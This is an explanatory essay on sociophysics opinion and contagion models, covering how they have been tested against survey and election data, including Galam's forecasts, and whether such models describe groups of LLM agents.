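# What sociophysics got wrong about human groups, and what that means for groups of AI agents

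## What do physicists' models of society say?

Sociophysics studies social behaviour with models and methods from statistical physics, which explains how matter behaves in bulk from the way its particles interact. Sociophysicists replace the particles with agents, which are simulated people. Each agent has an opinion or a habit and a rule for changing it after meeting others, and the researcher runs the simulation to see whether the group agrees, splits or stays mixed. The micro level is the behaviour of single agents, and the macro level is the group behaviour that results. A model whose rule governs opinions is called an opinion-dynamics model. Social contagion is the spread of a behaviour, belief or state between people through social ties.

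Critics inside and outside physics have long objected that people are not much like particles, and that hardly anyone checked the models against data. In the 2020s, researchers have also applied these models to groups of large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, that read and answer one another's messages. A rule that fits people badly might fit these groups better or even worse, and judging which requires knowing what the rules are.

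### From social physics to sociophysics

The idea of a physics of society is older than statistical physics. In 1835 the Belgian statistician Adolphe Quetelet published his essays on "social physics", in which he applied probability theory to data on crime, health and the human body. Schweitzer (2018) writes in *Sociophysics* that the French philosopher Auguste Comte had wanted that name for his own science of society, and coined the word "sociology" when he found that Quetelet had taken it. Physicists borrowed from social statistics before they contributed to the study of society. Maxwell and Boltzmann knew that birth and crime rates stay regular even though individual lives look erratic. In *Statistical physics of social dynamics*, a long review of the field, Castellano, Fortunato and Loreto (2007) think this probably played a part in the two men's decision to describe a gas by its statistics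 instead of trying to follow single molecules.

The modern field grew out of a model of a magnet. The Ising model, from 1924, puts a "spin" on each point of a grid, and each spin $s_i$ points up (+1) or down (−1). Neighbouring spins have less energy when they agree:

$$E = -J \sum_{\text{neighbours } i,j} s_i s_j, \qquad J > 0$$

Heat makes agreement less likely. In the usual simulation, a flip that lowers the energy always happens, and a flip that raises it by $\Delta E$ happens with probability $e^{-\Delta E/k_B T}$, where $T$ is the temperature and $k_B$ is a constant. Below a critical temperature, one direction takes over the grid. Above it, patches of up and down persist and cancel out. The magnet becomes a model of public opinion if "up" means yes, "down" means no, $J$ is peer pressure, and temperature is everything else that might sway a person.

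*Sociophysics* (Galam, Gefen and Shapir, 1982) applies this analogy to a strike in a large plant. Each worker's output runs from −1 (on strike) to +1 (working at full capacity). Total dissatisfaction rises when two workers behave differently, and pay can raise or lower it. The plant settles in the state where dissatisfaction, with an allowance for disorder, is lowest. If contact among the workers is strong and they respond readily to the mood around them, the whole plant works or strikes together. Near the tipping point, a small group calling for a strike can lead everyone to strike, and once a strike has begun, ending it takes higher pay than would have prevented it.

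That sounds like a strike, but any magnet behaves the same way below its critical temperature. The three physicists offered no data from a real plant and no way to measure the "effective salary" in their equations. They foresaw the objection that people are complicated and differ from one another, and answered it by appealing to universality, the fact that physical systems with different small-scale details can show the same large-scale behaviour.

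Similar work had appeared before the 1982 paper. Wolfgang Weidlich published a statistical model of polarization in 1971, and *Physics Today* carried a theory of social imitation in 1974. Galam acknowledges this in a personal testimony that shares the paper's main title, *Sociophysics*, but he still claims to have founded the field. He also recalls that the head of his department in Tel Aviv locked away the paper's typed manuscript, and that it was released only because a tenured colleague took responsibility for it.

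Sociophysics gained acceptance as computers became cheap. Schweitzer writes that between 1995 and 2005 physicists simulated almost everything, from opinions and the evolution of languages to marital infidelity, and tended to assume the mechanisms in their models without justifying them. Castellano and colleagues, who were part of the boom, wrote that the field had far more theory than evidence. They also gave the clearest statement of the field's aim, which was to find out how interactions between people create order, such as a shared opinion or a common language, out of initial disorder.

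### Rules that lead to agreement

The simplest rule is the voter model. Each agent holds one of two opinions. At every step the computer picks an agent $i$ at random, picks one of its neighbours $j$ at random, and has $i$ copy $j$:

$$s_i \leftarrow s_j$$

People in this model only copy one another, without voting, weighing arguments or noticing what most people think. Any finite, connected group still ends in unanimity, because once everyone agrees, copying can't change anyone's opinion. Chance decides which opinion wins, with known odds. If everyone can meet everyone and 30 per cent start with "yes", the chance that the whole group ends up with "yes" is exactly 30 per cent.

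Luck matters much less under majority rule. The computer draws a small discussion group at random, and all its members adopt the opinion that most of them hold. With groups of three, or any odd number, a large population moves to whichever opinion had more than half at the start. It also gets there quickly, in a time that grows with the logarithm of the population, whereas in a fully mixed voter model the time grows in proportion to the population.

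Even-sized groups can tie, and Galam's rule for ties produces his best-known result. Suppose that a tied group keeps the status quo. A group of four then adopts a reform only if at least three members favour it, so a share $q$ in favour becomes, after one round,

$$q' = q^4 + 4q^3(1-q)$$

Apart from 0 and 100 per cent, the only level of support that stays the same from one round to the next is about 77 per cent. A reform that starts with 70 per cent support therefore loses. Its support falls to 65, 57, 42, 20 and then 3 per cent in five rounds, even though every group that has a majority follows it. Opponents need only a little over 23 per cent at the outset to win, a figure that *The physics of public opinion* (Brazil, 2020) reports from Galam. The tie rule causes this result. It assumes that when a discussion is evenly balanced, people fall back on what they already have or on a prejudice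 they share. If a coin toss settled ties instead, the threshold would return to one half.

Many opinions are matters of degree, so a second family of models places them on a scale, usually from 0 to 1. In the DeGroot model, from 1974, each agent replaces its opinion with a weighted average of everyone's, its own included:

$$x_i(t+1) = \sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j(t), \qquad \sum_j w_{ij} = 1$$

Here $x_i(t)$ is the opinion of agent $i$ at time $t$, and $w_{ij}$ is the weight that $i$ gives to $j$'s opinion. All agents end up with the same opinion as long as each can influence every other, directly or through intermediaries, and each gives some weight to its own opinion. Weak connections slow this process but don't prevent it.

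### Why differences survive

This is a problem because people do influence each other, yet they do not all agree. The political scientist Robert Axelrod made the puzzle famous by asking why differences between people persist if contact makes them more alike. In *The Dissemination of Culture* (1997), he proposed that who influences whom depends on how similar people already are.

In his model a culture is a list of $F$ features, such as religion or cuisine, and each feature takes one of $q$ possible traits. The computer picks an agent and a neighbour and counts the features on which they match. They interact with probability

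$$\frac{\text{number of matching features}}{F}$$

and if they do, the agent copies one trait on which they differed. Two neighbours who share two features out of five interact 40 per cent of the time, and each interaction makes the next one likelier. Two neighbours with nothing in common never interact at all. This is homophily, the tendency of similar agents to be connected or to listen to each other more, and it can freeze a population into separate regions, each uniform inside and wholly unlike the next. When each feature has few possible traits, one culture usually takes over; when there are many, the patchwork survives, and on a regular grid a sharp transition separates the two outcomes.

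The patchwork is fragile, though. Castellano and colleagues describe later simulations in which agents occasionally changed a trait at random. Even a low rate of such changes dissolved the borders in a population of limited size, because a chance change eventually gives two neighbours who shared no traits something in common, and copying resumes.

Bounded confidence carries the same intuition over to opinions on a scale. It is the assumption that agents are influenced only by opinions close enough to their own, within a threshold $\varepsilon$. In the Hegselmann–Krause version every agent looks at the whole group at once and moves to the average of the opinions within reach:

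$$x_i(t+1) = \text{average of all } x_j(t) \text{ with } |x_i(t)-x_j(t)| \le \varepsilon$$

The Deffuant version has agents meet in random pairs. If the two are more than $\varepsilon$ apart, nothing happens. Otherwise each moves some fraction $\mu$ of the way towards the other, with $\mu$ at most one half:

$$x_i \leftarrow x_i + \mu(x_j - x_i), \qquad x_j \leftarrow x_j + \mu(x_i - x_j)$$

Either way, a population that starts evenly spread over the scale gathers into clusters, and once the clusters are more than $\varepsilon$ apart they stop influencing each other. The result depends on whether people meet in pairs or as a whole group. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$ and everyone free to meet everyone, a large population ends in two clusters under Deffuant's rule but reaches consensus under Hegselmann and Krause's. Castellano and colleagues put the threshold for consensus under Hegselmann and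 Krause's rule at about 0.2.

Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen explained lasting disagreement without any such cut-off. Their agents listen to everybody, as in DeGroot's model, but never quite let go of where they began:

$$x_i(t+1) = \lambda_i \sum_j w_{ij}\, x_j(t) + (1-\lambda_i)\, x_i(0)$$

The number $\lambda_i$, between 0 and 1, measures how open the agent is to influence. When it is 1, the equation is the same as DeGroot's, and when it is 0, the agent never changes its opinion. For values in between, opinions move closer together but stop short of agreement.

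### Three agents, three outcomes

An example with three agents shows how much depends on the choice of rule. Agents A, B and C have opinions 0, 0.4 and 1. All three are in contact, and each gives equal weight to all three opinions, including its own.

Under DeGroot's rule, each agent takes the average of 0, 0.4 and 1, which is 0.467. They agree after one round, and their opinions don't change after that.

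Suppose each agent now puts half its weight on that average and half on its own first opinion, as in Friedkin and Johnsen's equation with $\lambda = 0.5$. A moves to half of 0.467, which is 0.233. B moves to 0.433 and C to 0.733. The average of the three is still 0.467, so their opinions stay the same in every later round. They are closer together than at the start and in the same order, but the agents still disagree.

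Under Hegselmann and Krause's rule with a threshold of 0.5, A at 0 and B at 0.4 are close enough to influence each other, so both move to their average, 0.2. C is 0.6 away from B, its nearest neighbour, so it stays at 1. A and B now agree, and B, which started between the other two, is 0.8 from C instead of 0.6.

So the same three agents with the same contacts can reach consensus, a narrower spread or a split, depending on the rule. The threshold matters as much. If it rises from 0.5 to 0.65, B can hear C as well. After one round the opinions are 0.2, 0.467 and 0.7, which puts all three agents within reach of each other, and in the second round they settle on 0.456. A researcher can't predict the outcome from the starting opinions without knowing how the agents actually respond to each other.

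### One contact or several

Models of contagion usually follow something a person either has or has not taken up, such as a new app or a rumour. Simple contagion works like an infection. Each contact with an adopter carries the same chance $\beta$ of passing the behaviour on, so someone with $k$ such contacts adopts in a given round with probability

$$1-(1-\beta)^k$$

A single contact can be enough. In threshold contagion, which the literature usually calls "complex", a person adopts only when the share of contacts who have already done so reaches a threshold $\theta$:

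$$\text{adopt if } \frac{k}{n} \ge \theta$$

where $n$ is the number of contacts. Consider someone with ten friends, one of whom has adopted. If $\beta$ is 0.1, simple contagion gives that person a 10 per cent chance of following in each round, and about 88 per cent over twenty rounds. If $\theta$ is 0.25, the same person will wait for ever unless two more friends adopt.

The case for thresholds is that persuading people is harder than informing them. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), the most recent large review of opinion models, points out that changing someone's mind often takes several people, while passing on a piece of news takes one. The counterpart among opinion models is the q-voter model, in which an agent changes its opinion only if $q$ randomly chosen neighbours all hold the opposite view.

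### Agents that write, and what counts as a test

In every model so far, an opinion is a number or a label that a formula updates. An LLM agent, by contrast, is a large language model with a role, a memory and the ability to act or send messages. A researcher might tell it that it is a retired teacher who distrusts the government, show it what other agents have posted, and ask for a reply. Several agents that read and respond to one another form an agent group. The program has no equation for their opinions, so the researcher has to infer them from what the agents write or ask for them. Whatever rule the agents follow is implicit in the language model and the prompt.

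Starnini and colleagues describe a hybrid design from 2022 in which GPT-2, a forerunner of ChatGPT, wrote each agent's opinions and interpreted those of other agents, while explicit rules such as bounded confidence governed how opinions changed. In later designs, the language model also determines what an agent does and whether it changes its opinion.

Both sorts of model need calibration and validation, which are easily confused. Calibration means setting a model's assumptions or parameters from data, and validation means checking its predictions against data that were not used to set it up. Suppose that the same thousand people answer a question about immigration in three successive years. A researcher calibrates the model by finding the value of $\varepsilon$ that best predicts the second year's answers from the first year's. The researcher then validates it by running it forward another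 year and comparing the result with the third year's answers, provided those answers played no part in choosing $\varepsilon$. A close fit to the second year is little evidence for the model, since the researcher chose $\varepsilon$ to produce it. Even if the model fits the third year closely, it should also predict that year's answers better than a null model, a deliberately simple alternative such as "nobody changes their mind".

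Schweitzer wants modelers to calibrate how agents interact and then compare the simulated dynamics quantitatively with observations. He argues that most older sociophysics models could not have gone through either step, because their makers wanted general insights and did not design them for use with data. His counterexamples include forecasts of how an epidemic spreads through world air traffic.

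Calibration is less straightforward with LLM agents. They may have no $\varepsilon$ to adjust, but researchers must choose the language model, the prompt wording, how much memory each agent has and what persona it plays, and any of these choices could change what the group does. Some researchers write personas from real people's survey answers. This calibrates the agents' starting point, but the agents may not then influence one another as those people would.

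### Three claims that need different evidence

Talk of "modelling society with agents" can mean any of the following:

- An opinion or contagion model describes people.
- LLM agents can stand in for people in a simulation or an experiment.
- An opinion or contagion model describes LLM agents themselves.

A researcher who claims that a model describes people needs records of people changing their minds or behaviour. Brazil quotes the social psychologist Mirta Galesic, who builds such models herself, warning of the fine line between using one to guide exploration and reading it too literally. A researcher who claims that LLM agents can replace people needs to compare the two in the same situation, and for a simulation of a group, the comparison has to cover how members affect each other as well as what each says alone. The claim that a model describes LLM agents requires no data about people.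 Starnini and colleagues treat work on LLM agents themselves under a separate heading, since software that shops or negotiates on someone's behalf affects the world whether or not it behaves like a human.

Evidence for one claim can even count against another. Suppose a group of LLM agents averages its opinions exactly as DeGroot's equation predicts, while a group of people, given the same question and messages, hold on to their first views as Friedkin and Johnsen supposed. DeGroot's model would then describe the agents but not the people, and the better it fitted the agents, the less a researcher could learn from them about what the people would do.

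## Have the models predicted how real opinions change?

For decades, few sociophysicists checked whether their models predicted opinions better than assuming that nobody will change their mind. Some of the bluntest criticism has come from people who build such models. One of them, the physicist Pawel Sobkowicz, reviewed the field in 2009 and called for modellers and social scientists to work more closely together. *Models of Social Influence* (Flache, Mäs and colleagues, 2017) reviewed the field again and found that little had changed, and that the literature still could not reliably explain or predict how opinions shift in any particular real setting.

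### Criticism from inside the field

The usual excuse for not testing the models was a lack of data. Fortunato, Macy and Redner (2013), in their *Editorial* for a special journal issue on the physics of society, granted that social scientists had never had a record comparable to the planetary observations that Kepler and then Newton used. But the web and cheap computing were ending the shortage, and the editorial concluded that "Sociophysics models cannot avoid validation any more." Vazquez (2022), who also builds opinion models, repeated the warning in *Modeling and analysis of social phenomena*, an editorial for another special issue. He wrote that the classic models had attracted mathematicians, physicists and engineers but "gave very limited novel insight about opinion dynamics in real life", and that they did not interest sociologists. He thought reliable forecasts were not yet possible.

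Flache and colleagues wrote that researchers have used either Axelrod's model of culture or a bounded-confidence model in hundreds of papers, but rarely explain why they chose one over the other and almost never check whether the other would lead to the same conclusion. The reviewers also knew of no research that had measured the bounded-confidence threshold $\varepsilon$ or how it varies from person to person. It is hard to measure because the models treat an opinion as an exact number, whereas survey answers such as "strongly agree" put people in order without measuring how far apart they are.

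Mirta Galesic similarly complained to Brazil that many earlier sociophysicists designed their models without measuring any real social group. Gestefeld and Lorenz (2023) point out in *Calibrating an Opinion Dynamics Model to Empirical Opinion Distributions and Transitions* that when sociophysicists did check a model, they often asked only whether it could produce a known phenomenon such as polarization. Many different models can pass such a check.

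### A score against "no change"

Moor-Smith and Carpentras (2026), in *Testing the validity of multiple opinion dynamics models*, set out to give several models the same, harder test. They argue that previous comparisons with data often suited only one model or data set, seldom used earlier data to predict later data, and tended to produce a number that nobody could interpret. For example, a model with an error of 4.8 is more accurate than one with an error of 5.0, but both are useless if random guessing gives an error of 2.3.

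In their test, a model uses the spread of opinions in one wave (round) of a survey to predict the spread in the next. They measure the error by the Wasserstein distance, which is the least movement that would turn the predicted spread into the real one, counting both what share of people move and how far. If the two spreads differ only because a tenth of the population is at 0.6 instead of 0.4, the distance is 0.1 × 0.2, or 0.02. The model's total error is the sum of these distances over all the waves.

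They then work out the same total for a null model that copies each wave as its forecast for the next. Since its errors are simply the changes that took place, this total also measures how much opinion moved, and they call it the opinion drift. Their score, which they call explained variance, compares the two totals:

$$V = 1 - \frac{\text{total error of the model}}{\text{total error of "no change"}}$$

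A perfect model scores 1, one that does no better than copying scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0. If the drift is 0.4, for example, a model whose errors add up to 0.3 scores 0.25, and one whose errors add up to 0.5 scores −0.25.

Moor-Smith and Carpentras tested the bounded-confidence rules of Deffuant and of Hegselmann and Krause alongside two models that include more psychology. Carpentras and three colleagues had built one of these in *Deriving An Opinion Dynamics Model From Experimental Data* (2022), using an experiment in which people reported, before and after a social interaction, how strongly they agreed or disagreed. The other, by Peter Duggins, gives each agent its own levels of intolerance, susceptibility and conformity, and a limited social reach. For each model, a search program tried many settings and kept those with the lowest average error on the early waves.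 The researchers used the later waves for validation.

### Trial runs and freezing

A model could fail this test because the search program had missed the right settings. To rule that out, Moor-Smith and Carpentras first tested the program on artificial data. They used each model to generate 100 histories, each with 1,000 agents and ten waves, then had the program fit the same model to the first five waves without giving it the original settings. Where opinions had moved enough, the program found settings that predicted about as well as the true ones, though they were not always the same, since different settings can produce the same behaviour. A little random noise in the data did not worsen the results for three of the four models.

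Duggins's model was the exception. Even with the true settings, 72 per cent of its reruns did worse than a prediction of "no change". Each run draws new traits for the agents, so two runs with identical settings can produce different results.

In the trial runs, the program also tended to pick settings under which the agents hardly influenced one another when opinions in a history had barely moved or the noise was heavy. Moor-Smith and Carpentras call this freezing. In Deffuant's model, the program can cut the number of meetings between waves to almost none, or shrink $\varepsilon$ until no two agents are close enough to influence each other. In Duggins's model, it can reduce the agents' social reach to zero. A frozen model returns every wave unchanged, as the null model does, so its score is 0.

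### Six questions from the European Social Survey

Moor-Smith and Carpentras used data on real opinions from the European Social Survey, which has questioned people in more than 30 countries every two years since 2002. Many of its questions use a scale from 0 to 10. In one, quoted by Starnini and colleagues, people rate whether European unification has already gone too far (0) or should go further (10).

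Moor-Smith and Carpentras kept the eleven countries that had followed the standard procedure in all eleven rounds, converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1, and dropped every question with a total drift below 0.3. Most of the remaining questions were political. They chose six:

- attitudes to immigration in the United Kingdom
- trust in the United Nations in Slovenia
- satisfaction with democracy in Finland
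- trust in other people in Hungary
- happiness in Portugal
- religious belief in Portugal

On all six, the scores were close to zero. No model consistently predicted better than assuming no change, and the search program mostly chose settings that kept the simulated opinions from changing. Moor-Smith and Carpentras conclude that real opinions do not seem to change in the way any of the four models describes.

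A score near zero is close to the worst possible result here, because the search program can always freeze the simulated opinions. A model that fits badly will therefore end up near zero instead of far below it. The models matched "no change" because the search removed social influence, the process they were meant to describe.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose that half a population is at 0.4 and half at 0.6, and that by the next wave everyone has moved up by 0.05, perhaps because of good economic news. "No change" is then off by 0.05. Under Hegselmann and Krause's rule, any threshold of 0.2 or more brings everyone to 0.5, which is off by 0.10 on average and scores −1. A smaller threshold leaves both halves where they were and scores 0, so the best fit is a model in which nobody influences anybody with a different opinion. Deffuant's rule can't score above 0 here either.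 When two agents meet, one moves up by as much as the other moves down, so the average opinion stays the same, while the real average has risen. Moor-Smith and Carpentras did not test whether the shifts in the survey were mostly of this kind, but agents who only compromise with one another can't respond to outside events such as a recession or a war.

### How much the failure shows

Four models are a small sample of a very large literature, and Moor-Smith and Carpentras warn against generalizing to the rest. The European Social Survey also samples different people in each round, so its data show the spread of opinion in a country but not who changed their mind. If a thousand people moved from 3 to 7 on an opinion scale while another thousand moved from 7 to 3, the survey would show no change. A panel survey, which follows the same people over time, would show that all two thousand had changed.

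Two samples from the same country also differ a little by chance, and no model can predict that part of the drift. It may not be negligible, because the drift per interval is small even on the questions Moor-Smith and Carpentras selected for large change. A total drift of 0.3 over ten intervals is 0.03 per interval, or about a third of a point on the 0–10 scale.

The score also penalizes models with a lot of randomness. Such a model might give the right odds for several possible futures and still miss the one that happened, as Moor-Smith and Carpentras acknowledge. This matters most for Duggins's model, which usually scored worse than a prediction of "no change" even on data it had generated itself. Its failure on the survey is therefore only weak evidence against it. The survey result is much stronger evidence against the two bounded-confidence models, which are close to deterministic and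 did well in the trial runs.

### Better results elsewhere

Some researchers have brought models closer to data, though they have advanced calibration more than validation. Gestefeld and Lorenz calibrated their model to both real distributions of opinion and the transitions between opinions. Sven Banisch and Hawal Shamon used data on a whole population to estimate a setting for individual agents. Moor-Smith and Carpentras say this approach requires a very particular kind of data collection.

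A few studies have also made predictions. Carpentras and two colleagues used opinions about vaccination from 2018 to predict vaccination coverage in 2019, although Moor-Smith and Carpentras say it is unclear how to apply the method to other data. Flache and colleagues report that models of political decision-making, calibrated to detailed data, predicted the outcomes of climate-treaty negotiations well. In those models, social influence is only one part of strategic bargaining.

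Galesic's work comes closest to a forecast that an outsider can check. Before the 2018 midterm elections in the United States, she asked people how they would vote and how others in their social circle would vote. Brazil reports that this gave the Democrats a lead of 9 points, close to the actual 8.6, while people's own intentions alone gave 12. This supports the idea that social contacts carry information about a vote. It is weaker evidence for any particular rule of influence, because asking about friends can improve a poll just by reaching more people. Galesic also surveyed 94 people four times in 2016, and her model, which included their social networks and starting values, reproduced the pattern in which their beliefs changed. However, the group was small, and reproducing a pattern is easier than forecasting one.

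Voting can be quite predictable without modelling how voters change one another's minds. *The Geometry of Alliances* (2026) models where votes for eliminated candidates go in the second round of French elections. In a retrospective test, its calibrated model correctly predicted the winner in 421 of 466 contests from 2024, about 90 per cent.

### Galam's election forecasts

Galam has been bolder than most of his colleagues in publishing forecasts about specific votes. In a 2008 review of his own models, he lists successes including the far right's breakthrough in the first round of a French presidential election and almost evenly split votes in Germany, Italy and Mexico. The most impressive concerns the 2005 French referendum on a European constitution. Galam had warned that open debate would turn even a huge majority in favour of the European Union into a majority against it, and 55 per cent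 voted No.

He has since counted Brexit as a success for the same warning, but his model fits that case less well. Its tie rule favours the status quo or a shared prejudice. In 2005 the status quo meant No, because rejecting the treaty left things as they were. In 2016 the status quo was membership, so the rule would have helped Remain. The model gives a Leave victory only if the modeller assumes that prejudice against the European Union outweighed the status quo. That may be true, but without a measurement of that prejudice made before the vote, the model can fit either result.

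The forecast about Donald Trump depends on a similar judgement. In *The Trump phenomenon, an explanation from sociophysics*, dated August 2016, Galam uses $k$ for the probability that a tied group sides with Trump. If discussion groups have one to four members, in equal proportions, Trump needs about 85 per cent support to survive a long debate when $k$ is 0, but only about 15 per cent when $k$ is 1. Galam argued that Trump's shocking statements lost him supporters but also awakened "frozen" prejudices that voters consciously rejected, which switched $k$ from 0 to 1. In his worked example, support falls from 65 to 40 per cent in three rounds of discussion, drops to 16 per cent after a shocking statement, and then climbs past 50.

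In a second example, with a different mix of group sizes, Trump wins if the statement leaves him with 16.4 per cent and loses if it leaves him with 16.2, a difference too small for any poll to measure. Galam wrote that the numbers illustrated trends and were not exact predictions.

The forecast also came with conditions. Trump could win if he stirred up prejudices that Democrats and Republicans shared. If he stuck to the ones that had worked on Republicans, he was "doomed to fail", and if he became respectable, he would certainly lose. Galam called the prediction falsifiable, but wrote that a defeat for Trump would not disqualify sociophysics. He had no measure of which prejudices Trump had awakened, so he could have explained a defeat by saying that Trump had awakened the wrong ones.

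To Galam's credit, his prediction was risky, because most polls and analysts in August 2016 pointed to a Trump defeat. Four years later, he left out the conditions he had attached to it, writing in *Will Trump win again in the 2020 election?* (Galam, 2020) that "I predicted his victory against all odds". The same paper forecast a second win for Trump, who lost.

The French presidential election of 2017 was a different sort of case. Galam's opinion model agreed with the polls that Marine Le Pen would lose the run-off. But Galam (2017), in *Marine Le Pen can breach her glass ceiling*, showed that uneven turnout could reverse the result without anyone changing their mind. Let $I$ be the share of people who intend to vote for Le Pen, $x$ the turnout among them, and $y$ the turnout among her opponent's supporters. She wins if

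$$I > \frac{y}{x+y}$$

Galam suspected that many people who opposed Le Pen would not bring themselves to vote for Emmanuel Macron either, and would not admit this to pollsters. If 90 per cent of Le Pen's supporters and 65 per cent of Macron's turned out, she could win with 42 per cent of voting intentions. In *Abstention, France's Last Temptation*, written just before the vote, Galam said "I am not claiming any of this will happen on Sunday", only that it could.

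Le Pen received 33.9 per cent of the vote, against 38 per cent in polls two days earlier. Galam acknowledged in *Unavowed Abstention Can Overturn Poll Predictions* (2018) that turnout had indeed been uneven, but that this had hurt Le Pen. If the polls had her support right, her voters turned out at only about 84 per cent of the rate of Macron's. The formula's arithmetic is correct, but Galam could not use it to predict which side's voters would be more likely to stay at home.

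His record includes two correct forecasts that went against expectations, in 2005 and 2016, a clear miss in 2020, and some warnings that hardly any result could have contradicted. To find out whether this is better than luck, someone would have to collect all his forecasts, including any he doesn't list, and compare their accuracy with that of a rival method such as polling. For future forecasts, someone would also have to measure $k$ and record its value before the vote.

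### Explaining without forecasting

Many modellers reply that they never meant to forecast anything. Fortunato and colleagues accept that simple models can serve as thought experiments, showing what a set of assumptions would lead to in a large group. They give the example of neighbourhoods that become highly segregated even though the residents tolerate or even prefer diversity. We can learn from this result without predicting the map of a real city. Axelrod's model is useful in the same way, because it shows that people can copy each other and still remain different.

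Flache and colleagues quote the modeller Joshua Epstein's slogan, "If you didn't grow it, you didn't explain it", where growing a phenomenon means producing it in a simulation. They add a reply by Flache and Michael Macy that growing it explains nothing if you don't know how you did it. Moor-Smith and Carpentras acknowledge that modellers disagree about whether to aim for explanation or prediction. They chose prediction because they had policy in mind, and they don't accept chance as an excuse for failing at it, since a valid model of a fair die gives each face the same probability even though nobody can predict the next throw.

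The reply is fair when a modeller claims only that something could happen. It is much less convincing when a modeller says why opinion changed in a particular country, because the mechanism must then have operated there and should have left evidence. If bounded confidence was the mechanism, people should have moved towards acquaintances with similar views and ignored the rest. A researcher with the right panel data could check that without forecasting an election. A modeller who cites successful forecasts as evidence, as Galam does, also cannot dismiss the failed ones by saying the model was never meant to forecast.

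Opinion models must meet an even higher standard if they are used for policy advice, and they are already used in policy research. Lackner and colleagues (2025) combined a calibrated opinion model with a model of the economy and the climate to study public opinion about climate policy. Calibration helps, but if such a model's forecasts are no more accurate than assuming opinion won't change, a government has little reason to rely on them when deciding how fast to act.

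Flache and colleagues want researchers to state in advance whether they are exploring a theory or trying to match data. They also illustrate why a plausible explanation is not enough for a practical decision. In some models, agreement reinforces people's views, so algorithms that show them like-minded content polarize them. In other models, people move away from opinions they dislike, so the same algorithms reduce polarization by keeping opponents apart. Both kinds of model can explain how a society might polarize, but they would lead a regulator to opposite policies.

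## Why is reproducing a familiar pattern weak evidence for a model?

Modellers who make no forecasts usually support their model by showing that it produces a stylized fact, a broad pattern that researchers have seen in many data sets, such as lasting disagreement or a handful of people with most of the followers. This shows that the model's mechanism could have produced the pattern, but not that it did, because other mechanisms can produce the same pattern. The modeller also knew the pattern beforehand and could adjust the model until it appeared.

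### How much a match is worth

Bayes' theorem gives the effect of a match on the odds between two rival models, A and B:

$$\frac{P(A \mid \text{pattern})}{P(B \mid \text{pattern})} = \frac{P(A)}{P(B)} \times \frac{P(\text{pattern} \mid A)}{P(\text{pattern} \mid B)}$$

The last fraction is the likelihood ratio. Suppose the pattern has a probability of 0.9 under A and 0.8 under B. Seeing it multiplies the odds in favour of A by only 1.125 (0.9/0.8), so someone who thought the two models equally likely should now put A at 53 per cent. If the probability under B were 0.05, the same observation would multiply the odds by 18 and raise A from 50 to 95 per cent. A fits equally well in both cases, so a reader can't tell how strongly a match supports A without knowing how probable the pattern is under rival models.

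Adjustable parameters weaken the evidence further. Suppose A has a parameter with ten possible values, all equally plausible in advance, and only one produces the pattern. Once the modeller has found that value, the match looks perfect, but before any tuning the pattern had a probability of only 0.1 under A. If B produces the pattern 80 per cent of the time without tuning, the observation favours B by eight to one. Adding a new rule to a model has the same effect as tuning a parameter, and readers who see only the final version are less likely to notice it.

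A pattern known in advance can still be some evidence for a model if the model has nothing to adjust, because it could have failed to produce the pattern. Producing the pattern doesn't test the model if the modeller would have kept changing it until the pattern appeared.

Some sociophysicists, including Galam and Castellano and colleagues, defend simple agents by appealing to universality, the idea that small-scale details hardly affect the large-scale pattern. If that is right, nobody can infer people's psychology from the pattern, because many different rules for individuals would have produced it.

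### The curve of candidates' votes

Elections supply the field's best-known example. In 2007 Fortunato and Castellano, in *Scaling and universality in proportional elections*, studied systems with open lists, where people vote for a party and also for a favourite among its candidates. They measured each candidate's success against the average on the same list:

$$x = \frac{v}{N/Q}$$

Here $v$ is the candidate's votes, and $N$ is the total votes for the $Q$ candidates on the list. The distribution of $x$ had almost the same shape in three Italian elections between 1958 and 1987, one in Poland and one in Finland. It was close to lognormal, so the logarithm of $x$ roughly followed a bell curve, with mean −0.54 and variance 1.08. Under the lognormal fit, about 70 per cent of candidates get less than their list's average, and about 2 per cent get more than five times the average.

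Fortunato and Castellano concluded that voters everywhere follow the same simple dynamics, and they proposed word of mouth as the mechanism. In their model, each candidate persuades some acquaintances, who try to persuade their own acquaintances, and so on until the number of convinced voters equals the party's total. They set three parameters. The number of contacts per person follows a power law with exponent 2.45, nobody has fewer than 10 contacts, and each attempt at persuasion succeeds with probability 0.25. The simulated curve closely matched the real one. The simulated curve changed only slowly when they varied the parameters, so the match did not depend on one exact combination of values.

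The shared curve depends on the rules of the election. Chatterjee, Mitrović and Fortunato (2012), in *Universality in voting behavior*, checked 15 countries, ten of which used open lists. Results from Denmark and Estonia fit the curve, as did those from the original three countries. Slovenia, Greece, Switzerland, Brazil and Uruguay did not fit, although Fortunato and Castellano had expected other countries with open lists to do so. Chatterjee and colleagues attributed each exception to a peculiarity of the country's voting system. Swiss voters, for instance, can give one candidate two votes and choose candidates from several parties. These explanations were proposed after the results were known. Estonia provides a better test because it switched from semi-open to fully open lists in 2002, and its results moved onto the common curve.

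The similarity between countries is real and has a good deal to do with how the ballot works, but it is still weak evidence for word of mouth in particular. *Competing opinions and stubbornness* (Burghardt, Rand and Girvan, 2014) matched the same curve with a different model. Fortunato and Castellano's model gave each candidate a separate tree of potential supporters, so candidates never competed for the same voter. In the later model, all candidates compete on one network, voters can switch candidates, and voters become harder to persuade the longer they have held an opinion. Burghardt and colleagues found that neither model fit significantly better than the other.

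Their model could also fit the data in more than one way. It matched the Polish results when 6 per cent of voters started out with a preference and each attempt at persuasion had a basic success rate of 0.1. It matched them about as well when everyone started with a preference and the rate was 0.65. Most voters begin the campaign undecided in the first version and none do in the second, and we can't tell from the vote totals which is closer to the truth.

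### Voters who copy and voters who move

Fernández-Gracia, Suchecki and colleagues (2013) separated calibration from validation more carefully in *Is the Voter Model a model for voters?* They began with two regularities in United States presidential elections from 1980 to 2012. The spread of a party's vote share across counties stayed about the same, with a standard deviation of roughly 11 percentage points. Nearby counties also voted alike, and the correlation between counties' vote shares fell with the logarithm of distance.

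In their model, each agent copies people it meets in the county where it lives or the county where it works, but not always accurately. Census data supplied the populations and commuting patterns. The researchers gave home and work equal weight because people spend about the same number of waking hours in each. They then tuned the amount of copying error until the spread between counties matched the real spread, and chose how much real time each model step represented based on how quickly real counties drifted. The model also reproduced the correlation with distance, which they had not used for tuning.

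That is better evidence than a match with the spread alone. But it is weaker than it looks, because physicists expect the same logarithmic decline when something diffuses across a two-dimensional surface. Burghardt and colleagues, whose model also produces the decline, point out that many other models can too.

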